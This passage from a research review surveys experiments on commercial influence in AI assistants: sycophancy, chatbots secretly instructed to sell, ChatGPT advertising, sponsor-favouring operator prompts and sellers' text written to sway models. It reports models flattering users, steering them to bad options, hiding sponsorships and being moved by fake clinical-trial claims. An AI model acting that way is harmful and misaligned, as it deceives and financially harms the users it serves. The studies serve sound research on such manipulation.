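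The two later experiments reminded people of the payments before every question. In these experiments, the payments made people with AI somewhat more willing to decline to answer, but still far less willing than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer that was already there, or took its fluency as a sign of knowledge. Telling participants in advance how often the AI was right would help to separate these explanations. Sensible trust probably doesn't fully explain the results, since Skitka's students knew that their computer aid sometimes failed and still often followed its wrong instructions.

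Neither set of experiments shows that confident wording caused the errors, because neither compared confident and tentative versions of the same wrong answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave also did not test whether the chatbot's human-like features mattered. The evidence that wording matters comes from the experiments on hedging.

### Answers that agree with the user

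People may also accept an answer because it tells them what they want to hear. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users more than the facts justify. If a buyer is leaning towards an SUV and asks whether it is a good choice, a sycophantic assistant will find reasons to approve.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

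Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of agreeable chatbots on 2,405 people in three preregistered experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that people rated the agreeable answers about 9% higher for quality.

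In the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts, how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the answer took their side. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference, and neither did whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a person. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. The machine heuristic could therefore make flattery more persuasive, since praise seems more sincere when its source has no apparent motive.

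In the imagined conflicts, the agreeable answer was compared with one that sided with the people who had judged the writer to be wrong. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them surer. Hovland and Weiss had the same problem in 1951, because every article in their study had a name on it. All three experiments also measured what people said they would do about a conflict, not what they did.

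In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants who stood to win £97 in a lottery decided in advance how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Other participants are a fairer comparison for the chatbot than Reddit users, who tend to be argumentative.

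ChatGPT endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People also found ChatGPT more trustworthy and more convincing, both by about 0.9 standard deviations. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was significant. A moderate effect is still possible. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's effect compared with no advice, calculated back from the test result, runs from lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1.

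So little may have changed because the model shifted its advice towards the users' own views, which gave them little reason to change their minds. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with users, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested.

Agreement by itself therefore seems better at confirming a choice than at changing one. It could still help a seller, because participants who felt that their adviser agreed with them tended to find the adviser less manipulative. An assistant that first praised a shopper's taste might arouse less suspicion when it then recommended a sponsored product, but neither Cheng's experiments nor Maier's tested this.

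## 2024 and 2025: first experiments with chatbots told to sell

In 2024 researchers began testing chatbots used for selling. They wrote operator instructions that favoured certain products, then recorded what people chose or what they thought of the answers. In the puzzle and film experiments, by contrast, the wrong answers benefited nobody.

### Two novels by the same author

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked people in the UK to choose between two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The books had similar prices and ratings on Amazon, so most people probably had no strong reason to prefer one. Participants had ten minutes to ask a GPT-4 chatbot about the books, and then said which one they would want to buy, though they didn't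 buy either.

The chatbot had hidden instructions to favour one book subtly, by playing up its strengths and playing down its weaknesses, but not to lie. The favoured book was *Norwegian Wood* for some participants and *Kafka on the Shore* for the rest. In a typical conversation, the chatbot mentioned the favoured book about 15 times and the other about 9 times.

The analysis covered 528 people. They were about 36 percentage points more likely to choose a book when the chatbot promoted that book than when it promoted the other one. The study had no group with a neutral chatbot. Werner and colleagues argue that such a group's result would have been midway between the other two, but it could have been anywhere between them.

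Even so, the gap gives a reasonable estimate of the share moved. Let p be the share of people who would choose *Norwegian Wood* after a neutral chat. Suppose that promotion wins over the same fraction s of those who would have chosen the other book, whichever book the chatbot promotes. Promoting *Norwegian Wood* then raises its share to p + s(1 − p), and promoting *Kafka on the Shore* lowers it to p − sp. The gap between them is

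[p + s(1 − p)] − [p − sp] = s.

If the chatbot was equally good at selling both books, the share moved was therefore about 36%, whatever people's tastes were to begin with.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the chatbot had tried to influence them and, if so, towards which book. Despite the paper's title, 61% noticed the steering. Of those, 96% named the right book, so hardly any can have been guessing. The chatbot still influenced the choices of people who had noticed. It may have influenced the others more, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.09).

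These detection figures probably don't carry over to commercial assistants. To avoid deceiving participants, the researchers had told them beforehand that the chatbot served a seller who preferred to sell certain books. This must have made some people look for bias. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so we can't know how many people would have called an unbiased one biased.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of the conversation sold the book. Werner and colleagues had three other language models read the transcripts, and a majority of the three found persuasive arguments in 98% of the conversations and questions about the person's tastes in 83%. But the researchers did not vary these techniques, and hearing one title more often could also have helped.

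### Advertisements that look like references

A company could also slip advertisements into answers about something else. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that did this in *GenAI Advertising*. It inferred the topic of the conversation and the user's likely interests, picked one of ten suitable products at random, and worked that product into its reply.

In the experiment, 179 Americans used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. They thought the researchers were studying the chatbot's personality. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30 people.

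Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer realised these were advertisements. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it.

Of the six versions, GPT-4o with hidden advertisements got the highest average ratings for credibility, helpfulness and relevance, higher than GPT-4o without advertisements. Participants' comments suggest this may be because the advertisements often included links, which some people mistook for references. One participant thought the chatbot was drawing on credible sources. Li and Aral found that references raise trust even when one is broken or irrelevant, so an advertisement could gain credibility by looking like a citation. Another participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy.

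The advertisements probably didn't make the answers better. In a separate test by Tang and colleagues, GPT-4o graded a smaller model's answers to 80 standard tasks and scored them lower in every category when the model was advertising. That test used different questions and no human judges, so it isn't directly comparable with the participants' ratings, but its result was the opposite.

People responded less favourably to advertisements from GPT-3.5, which had difficulty leaving products out when users asked it to. Those who saw its unlabelled advertisements felt more negative about the products than any other group. Hidden advertising may therefore become more effective as models get better at fitting it into a useful answer.

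The preference for answers with advertisements needs confirming. With about 30 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, so smaller gaps in the ratings could easily be chance. The chatbot also advertised in every reply where the product was even slightly relevant, which probably made the advertising easier to notice than in a commercial service.

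Tang and colleagues measured opinions, not purchases. The closest behaviour to shopping came from 27 people who asked the chatbot about a product it had advertised. About 18 asked about the advertising itself or told the chatbot to stop. One of them asked whether someone was paying it to advertise and reported that it said no.

### Spending more while trusting less

Participants in those two experiments had no money at stake. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people in a laboratory 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon, and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search, another ChatGPT, and a third Google's Gemini. The fourth used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive items within the budget.

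People who used any of the chatbots spent more on average than people who searched. The increase was largest with the version that pushed expensive items, at over one euro, or about 7% of the budget. Zac and Gal write in ProMarket that the chatbot users' purchases had no better Amazon ratings. The chatbot users also reported less trust than the people who searched, and found the task harder.

People trusted the chatbots less but still spent more when using them. This seems strange because the authority effect and the machine heuristic both work by making advice more believable, so less trust should mean less influence. Zac and Gal attribute the result to which products the chatbots showed and how they described them.

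Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots more often suggested established "top brands", which usually cost more. This can raise spending even if the shopper doesn't believe the advice. Suppose a search page shows black T-shirts at 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14 euros, and a chatbot suggests only the last three. A suspicious shopper who always buys the cheapest option will pay 9 euros instead of 6, and one who always buys the middle option will pay 11 instead of 9. To avoid overpaying, they would have to look for shirts the chatbot had left out, without any sign in its answer that cheaper ones existed.

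Familiarity may have added to this effect. In Hoyer and Brown's peanut butter experiment, students who recognised a brand sampled fewer alternatives, and T-shirt buyers may likewise have stopped comparing once they saw a name they knew. But Zac and Gal's results don't separate the effect of recognising a brand from the effect of being offered it. When they tested the models without shoppers, a few established brands also dominated the top recommendations. Later research on models examined this pattern more closely.

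The chatbot with the sales instruction also used slightly more positive and emotional language. It asked one person who wanted a black T-shirt, "why not invest just a bit more", and suggested that a better shirt would last longer. A shopper can find this argument convincing without trusting the chatbot, because it sounds reasonable. It also shifts attention from today's price to the cost over several years, which is much harder to check.

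Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also raised spending without being told to, and this part of the effect is bias that nobody paid for. The increase of over one euro is measured against ordinary search, so it includes whatever ChatGPT would have added without the sales instruction, and the effect of the instruction alone must have been smaller.

Frustration could also explain why spending rose while trust fell, even if the chatbot persuaded no one. The chatbot users found the task harder, and someone tired of searching may buy the first acceptable shirt without comparing prices. The same frustration could have lowered their trust.

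The averages could also hide a few shoppers who trusted the chatbot and spent much more, while the rest distrusted it and spent about the same as they would have otherwise. Zac and Gal concluded that general trust did not cause the effect. But Anderl and colleagues found that people can distrust chatbots in general and still believe a particular answer.

Still, other experiments also suggest that steering people doesn't require extra trust. Many of Werner's participants knew the chatbot was pushing a book, and it influenced their choices anyway. Skitka's students had also relied on a computer aid that they underrated. If much of the influence comes from the list of options, a warning that only makes shoppers more suspicious may not help much, because they would still choose from the same list.

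It is less certain that the extra money was wasted. Buyers may take the price into account when they rate a shirt, so a cheap shirt and a better, more expensive one can have the same rating. The experiment also had only about 66 people per group, if the groups were equal. That is enough to reliably detect a difference in ratings of about half a standard deviation, but not a small improvement. Some shoppers may simply have liked the brand.

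### Pushing people towards bad options

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, avoided some of this uncertainty by designing options that were bad for the user. Each of their 233 participants played someone with stated needs in three imaginary situations. About half dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker on a limited budget, and the others with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

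Each situation had one good option and three bad ones. For purchases, the bad options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an over-budget product with unnecessary features, and a product that was cheap at first but required a costly subscription. None of the products had a brand name, so familiarity could not affect the choice.

Participants rated the four options, talked to a GPT-4o assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. The manipulative one could earn 100 points for persuading the user to take a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and nothing for the good one. A third version had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. All three versions received the participant's personality test results.

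Sabour and colleagues treated the option that a person rated highest as their choice. With the two manipulative assistants, people switched to a bad option in 61.4% and 59.6% of purchases, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. (The abstract gives slightly different figures.) These switches include moves from one bad option to another, so it is clearer to look at where people ended up. Adding the people who started with a bad option and kept it gives these approximate totals:

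| Assistant | Purchases ending with a bad option | Emotional problems ending with a bad option |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52% | 34% |
| Hidden aim | 85% | 63% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 84% | 60% |

With the simpler manipulative assistant, the share moved to a bad option was (85 − 52) ÷ (100 − 52), or about 69%, for purchases and about 44% for emotional problems.

The neutral assistant helped people, who moved to the good option in 32% of purchases after talking to it. The gap between the groups therefore includes the loss of that help as well as the damage from bad advice, so it doesn't show how much worse off people were than they would have been with no assistant.

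The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices, so a short instruction may be all a seller needs. When the assistant with the list discussed purchases, it most often talked about how enjoyable the product would be (30% of its replies) or steered the conversation away from drawbacks (23%). It made up information in only about 4% of replies. Werner's chatbot had also steered people, despite being told not to lie. Checking an assistant's statements for errors would therefore miss much of this steering.

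Few participants mentioned suspicion. Among those making purchases, 5 of 38 people who used the simpler manipulative assistant commented on signs of a hidden motive, compared with 11 of 38 who used the version that had the list and none of the 40 who used the neutral one. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about this directly, so more people may have noticed. Most people who used the manipulative assistants still found them helpful.

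The main weakness is that participants chose for an imaginary person and lost nothing by choosing badly. Even with the neutral assistant, they chose a bad option in about half of the purchases, so many may not have seen these options as bad. Someone might reasonably stretch a budget for a better fitness tracker. Such reasons would have been ruled out if the bad options had been dominated, meaning worse than another product in some way and better in none, but no product was. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a later experiment in which people chose between two index funds, one strictly better than the other.

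The main comparisons also treated each person's three decisions as if they came from three different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are, but a second analysis that accounted for this still found a large effect.

### Small samples and missing comparisons

The four experiments had about 1,200 participants in total, and only the 265 in Zac and Gal's study bought anything. The researchers gave those shoppers 15 euros to spend on an inexpensive item. People might check more carefully before buying a car with their own savings, or they might rely on the assistant more because cars are harder to judge.

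The results can't be combined into a single estimate of how well steering works, because each study compared its chatbot with something different: a chatbot selling the other book (Werner), the same model without advertisements (Tang), ordinary search (Zac and Gal), or an assistant that tried to help (Sabour). So although the share moved was 69% in Sabour's study and 36% in Werner's, Sabour's assistant wasn't necessarily twice as persuasive as Werner's chatbot.

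None of the four studies compared a chatbot that promoted a product with a search page that promoted the same product, so they couldn't show whether conversation sells better than the sponsored listings shoppers already see. Testing this properly would take more people, a wide range of real products and a random choice of which ones to promote, as in the larger trials of 2026.

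## 2026: how advertisers, sellers and known brands reach the answer

In the first sales experiments, the researchers wrote the operator instruction themselves. In everyday use, commercial influence can reach people who ask an assistant for advice in four ways. An advertiser can buy a labelled advertisement beside the answer. The company running the assistant can instruct the model to favour a sponsor. The model can favour brands that were common in its training data, without anyone paying. Sellers can write web pages and product descriptions that influence the model when it reads them. Companies document the labelled advertisements, but most of the evidence on the other three routes comes from tests on models, with no human shoppers.

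### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). The test began on 9 February with logged-in American adults who used the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription.

OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company labels each ad as sponsored and separates it visually from the answer. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad but can't read conversations. People on the free version can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

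A separate system chooses the advertisement. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that infers what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs an auction. Qiu and Mei describe this as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. Suppose one headphone maker bids $2.00 a click and its advertisement scores 0.5 for relevance, while another bids $1.50 and scores 0.8. The usual version of such an auction multiplies bid by relevance, so the lower bidder wins by 1.2 to 1.0 and pays $1.25 a click, the bid that would match its rival's score (1.0 ÷ 0.8).

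If the model that writes the answer never sees these bids, they can't directly affect its wording. But the promise covers more than the auction. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model trained to bring in advertising revenue, and notes that they can't inspect the training.

OpenAI has changed some of the rules around the promise. In February, it kept advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company allowed some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March. OpenAI also said in February that it matched advertisements to past chats as well as the current topic, but in August *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec,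 2026) reported that it used only the current conversation. OpenAI's setting for controlling the use of past chats may explain the difference.

By 11 August, OpenAI had launched advertisements in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. How often people see them depends heavily on what they ask. In *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, Deda (2026) reports that the marketing software company SE Ranking studied more than 50,000 commercial prompts. ChatGPT showed an advertisement on about 26% of them, compared with 29% for Google's AI Mode in SE Ranking's earlier research. Search Engine Land adds that all the ChatGPT advertisements appeared below the answer and about one in seven was unrelated to the prompt.

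Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* gives a much higher figure, 72%, for prompts with phrases such as "where to buy" or "under $300". Advertisements were much rarer when the prompt asked about a quality, such as which car is most comfortable. Someone still deciding what to buy therefore sees fewer advertisements than someone ready to buy, and relies more on the answer itself.

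The ads may not yet be good value for advertisers. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google's ads, but one advertiser paid $1.72. If those figures are typical, sellers have a strong reason to try to appear in the answer itself instead of in an ad below it.

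### What the other companies promise

Qiu and Mei collected the official policies of the main assistants as of May 2026:

| Assistant | Stated policy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled advertisements below the answer, which they do not influence |
| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation |
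| Claude (Anthropic) | No advertisements, no advertiser influence on answers and no unrequested product placements |
| Perplexity | Product listings that advertisers can't pay to join |
| Meta AI | Conversations may be used to target advertisements on Meta's other services |

Copilot introduces each advertisement with an "ad voice", a message explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. This makes the advertisement sound somewhat like an answer, although it is still labeled and kept separate.

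These policies can change as companies look for revenue. According to Quartz, Google has signalled that Gemini will eventually carry ads, while Perplexity, an early adopter of ads, has pulled back because its executives feared users would "start doubting everything". Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* quotes the slogan of Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign, "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

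Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly documents an auction for space inside the text of an answer. This is evidence only of what companies disclose, so outsiders need another way to check what they do.

### Checking OpenAI's promise

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa carried out an early independent audit of ChatGPT's advertisements, described in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* (2026). They created 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and ethnic make-up. In more than 127,000 conversations, the accounts received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised, and usually promoted a company rather than a specific product.

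Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so a difference of $50,000 made the odds about 64% lower for the richer account (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The cause isn't clear from the audit. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the simulated conversations may have differed. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an October article for the Brookings Institution, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) returned to the question of who sees the advertisements.

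The audit's findings on placement support the visible part of OpenAI's promise. To test whether advertising changes the answers, researchers would have to ask the same questions with and without it, for example before and after a company starts a campaign. If ChatGPT named a headphone brand in 30% of answers before the campaign and 35% after, researchers would need about 1,400 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance threshold. That is too many for an ordinary user to collect, but far fewer than the 127,000 conversations in the audit.

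Even then, a rise would not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise. The company might have updated the model between the two periods, or the campaign might have put more text about the headphones on the web for the model to find.

OpenAI reported in March that advertising had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This doesn't show that advertising leaves the answers unchanged, because users who can't tell whether an answer has changed have no reason to trust it less.

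### When the operator favours a sponsor

A company that runs an assistant can also promote a product through the operator instruction. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models from seven families respond to such an instruction. Each model acted as a booking agent for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instruction suggested giving those airlines priority but left the decision to the model.

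In the first experiment, a customer asked for a recommendation and the model had two flights to choose from. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much and was otherwise no better. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random for each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline can't explain the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight that nobody had sponsored. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, often without saying that it was sponsored. These are the averages for five of the newer models:

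| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight (first experiment) | Left out the sponsorship when mentioning the flight (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Across all models in the second experiment, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship, while 21% left out the price. In this table, the model that pushed the sponsored flight least also disclosed the sponsorship least. Wu and colleagues call omitting the sponsorship concealment, but they measured only whether the reply mentioned it. A model may have treated the sponsorship as irrelevant, though the customer still wouldn't learn of it from the reply.

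The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, but some models described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had asked for. Grok 4.1 Fast did so about 95% of the time. Fact-checking the replies would not have revealed this steering, as with Werner's bookselling chatbot.

The models also treated customers differently. They recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to customers whose occupations suggested wealth and 49% to those whose occupations suggested hardship. To find out what drove the choice, Wu and colleagues told the models the customer's wealth and the commission rate, then fitted this equation to the recommendations:

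log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = a − b × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + c × commission.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight divided by the chance that it doesn't. The term a is the model's tendency to recommend that flight before it takes account of either side's money, b is its sensitivity to the customer's cost, and c is its sensitivity to the company's income. Most models had a fairly high a and a positive b, but c was less consistent. The suggestion in the instruction seems to have mattered more than the company's potential earnings, although models that already favoured the sponsored flight in nearly every trial could hardly recommend it more often when the commission was bigger.

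An instruction to serve only the customer helped with many models, but it often backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues also tested a more harmful product, payday loans, with an instruction to promote the lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models recommended the loans to people in financial trouble at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so 1% of the time or less.

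The flight rates come from a single scenario in which the options differed mainly in price, and companies have since released newer models. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on twelve models and looked for ways users could avoid the sponsored recommendation.

These experiments show that an operator could steer recommendations with a sentence or two, but not that any major assistant does so. Travel and retail companies have the clearest motive, because their chatbots already recommend products the companies sell.

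### Brands the model already knows

A model can favour a product without being told to. Zac and Gal found that a few established brands dominated chatbots' clothing recommendations, but those brands may also have made better clothes. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, isolated the effect of the brand name. They gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredient description.

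The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. Because nothing else separated the ten products, even a very slight leaning towards familiar names could decide every trial.

To measure how strong the leaning was, Chu and Hou gave an invented brand a small advantage and compared it with the real one. With the smallest advantage they tried, the invented brand won 64% to 80% of the time, depending on whether it had a better rating, a lower price, more reviews or better ingredients. They estimate that 0.075 of a star, or a discount of about 7%, would let it win half the time. Results varied widely by model. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

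Across a larger set of trials, product specifications accounted for 82% of the variation in the models' rankings and brand for 1.2%. Those percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. In a shop where every moisturiser has about 4.5 stars and costs about the same, brand would account for much more.

The lists also gave unknown brands a better chance than they often have. A model answering from memory can recommend only products that appeared in its training data, which may not include a new company's moisturiser, however high its rating.

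Favouring the known brand isn't necessarily a mistake. Goldstein and Gigerenzer's recognition heuristic works when better products tend to be better known, and a brand that buyers can find nothing about is a risk. Chu and Hou's explanation, that models pick up the preference from their training data, is plausible but untested, because they did not vary how often a name appeared in that data. Nobody pays for the recommendation when the model makes it, although years of advertising may have helped make the name common.

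### Text that sellers write for the model

Sellers who can't make their brand famous can change what the model reads about it. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after the older practice of writing pages to rank well in search engines. Chu and Hou tested it by adding one kind of sales language to an invented brand's description, while leaving the specifications identical and the real brand's description neutral. These are the averages for the three models:

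| Added to the invented brand's description | Invented brand recommended |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 4% |
| Authority, such as a made-up clinical trial | 73% |
| Social proof, such as users' testimonials | 51% |
| Anchoring, which sets a reference point for comparison | 13% |
| Scarcity, such as limited stock | 12% |
| Loss aversion, which stresses what the buyer would miss | 10% |

The authority claims had as much effect as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15% discount, and cost nothing to invent. Stronger claims raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 69% to about 93% but cut Claude Sonnet's from 55% to 9%.

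The products in Chu and Hou's test were equally good on paper, so a model influenced by the claim was not recommending a worse one. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attached the cues to slightly worse options. In the shopping test, the best product met every requirement in the user's request and each alternative missed one. The researchers then gave one alternative a fake famous brand, a claim that it had sold more than 10,000 units in a month, or an urgent offer. They ran similar tests with job candidates and academic papers.

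The models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, could identify the best option but frequently chose the worse one after the researchers added a cue. The researchers deliberately kept the difference in quality small, because models easily spot the better option when the gap is wide. As with brand names, the cues matter most when the options are similar in quality.

A trick that works for one seller may stop working when everyone uses it. Chu and Hou returned to their lists of ten and varied how many of the nine invented brands made authority claims. Invented brands that made no claim received no recommendations once a rival had made one, so the average for each brand making a claim follows from the known brand's share:

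| Invented brands making the claim | Known brand recommended | Average for each brand making the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rivals do, each seller does better by making the claim, but when all nine make it, they gain almost nothing and the known brand wins again. Tailored cover letters from freelancers similarly lost their value once software could write them for anyone.

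Unlike the models in these tests, a live assistant has to find the seller's page before the claim can have any effect, and it might look for the clinical trial and discover that there wasn't one. But sellers can also reach assistants through the outside tools that assistants increasingly use, many of which connect through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures advertisements that such tools already place in the results they send back to the model. The user may not see these advertisements, only the answer the model writes after reading them.

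### From the model to the user

All of these tests measured models, and none of them shows how many people would have bought the flight or the moisturiser. To affect a purchase, the cue has to change what the model recommends, and the recommendation then has to change what the user chooses. If the cue reaches the user only through the recommendation, then

rise in buyers = rise in recommendations × effect of a recommendation on choice.

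The authority claim raised an invented brand's recommendation rate from about 4% to 73%, or 69 percentage points. In a hypothetical example, if 50% of shoppers buy a product when the assistant recommends it and 10% buy it when the assistant recommends something else, a recommendation raises the share of buyers by 40 points. The authority claim would then raise that share by 0.69 × 40, or about 28 points. If shoppers ignored the assistant, the claim would not increase sales, even though it changed the recommendations.

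The model can also make the cue harder to resist. A shopper who reads about a cream's clinical trial on the seller's page knows who is making the claim and can discount it. After the assistant has merged that page with others, the shopper may read only that the cream is "clinically tested" or the best choice. The models in Chu and Hou's test mostly disregarded scarcity and other obvious sales pressure, which are also the tactics most likely to make a shopper suspicious. The answer may therefore sound more neutral than its sources.

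Known brands have a further advantage because the shopper may recognise the name too. The recommendation and the feeling of familiarity then seem like two separate reasons to buy, but both may come from the same years of advertising, in which case the second adds little or no evidence. An unknown brand that uses a made-up trial to get the model to recommend it lacks this advantage, and some shoppers will pass over a name they have never seen.

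## 2026: large trials of sponsored and conflicted advice

Two large trials in 2026 measured what people chose when an assistant promoted some options over others. In one, shoppers picked from thousands of real books, and the assistant promoted a random selection of them. In the other, people picked between two investment funds, one of which always paid less, so the results also show whether the advice left them worse off.

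### Search, chat and a sales pitch

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked them to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles with an average price of $7.40. About 400 people used a search page. The rest used an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2.

The search page listed ten books at a time and put two sponsored ones at the top. The assistants fetched five at a time, one of them sponsored. Either way, a random fifth of the books on display were sponsored.

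The assistant had four versions. The placement-only version showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally, using the catalogue's own text. The persuasion version had an operator instruction to nudge people towards the sponsored book. The third version had the same instruction, but participants were warned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted product. The fourth version had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

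| Version | Chose a sponsored book | 95% confidence interval | Share moved, compared with placement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 18.3% to 26.5% | |
| Assistant, placement only | 26.8% | 22.5% to 31.2% | |
| Assistant, persuasion | 61.2% | 56.4% to 65.9% | 47% |
| Assistant, persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 50.6% to 60.4% | 39% |
| Assistant, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 35.9% to 45.5% | 19% |

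For the ordinary persuasion version, the calculation is

share moved = (61.2 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) = 34.4 ÷ 73.2 ≈ 47%.

The sales pitch therefore persuaded nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. Measured against the 20% expected by chance, that share would be about 52%, but this figure includes the effect of showing the sponsored book first.

The rate was 22.4% with the search page and 26.8% with the chat, a difference that was not significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point fall to a 13-point rise. Experiments on false health claims had suggested that the chat format can make people less critical, but in this trial the chat format led to few extra book sales, if any, unless the assistant was instructed to sell.

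Putting sponsored books at the top of the search page also had little effect. The students in the Google eye-tracking experiment had relied much more on the ranking, perhaps because they were looking for a fact. Someone choosing a book can read the description and decide whether it appeals to them.

The trial had no search page with persuasive text, so the jump from 26.8% to 61.2% combines the effect of better sales copy with the effect of reading it in a conversation. A search page with a glowing paragraph under each sponsored book and a dull line under the others might work just as well. A conversation lets the seller ask what the shopper likes and adapt the pitch, but the trial can't show how much that adds.

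### What the label changed

With the label and warning, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The adjusted confidence interval runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so they may still have helped somewhat. But even a 15-point fall would have left about 46% of people choosing a sponsored book, far more than with the placement-only assistant.

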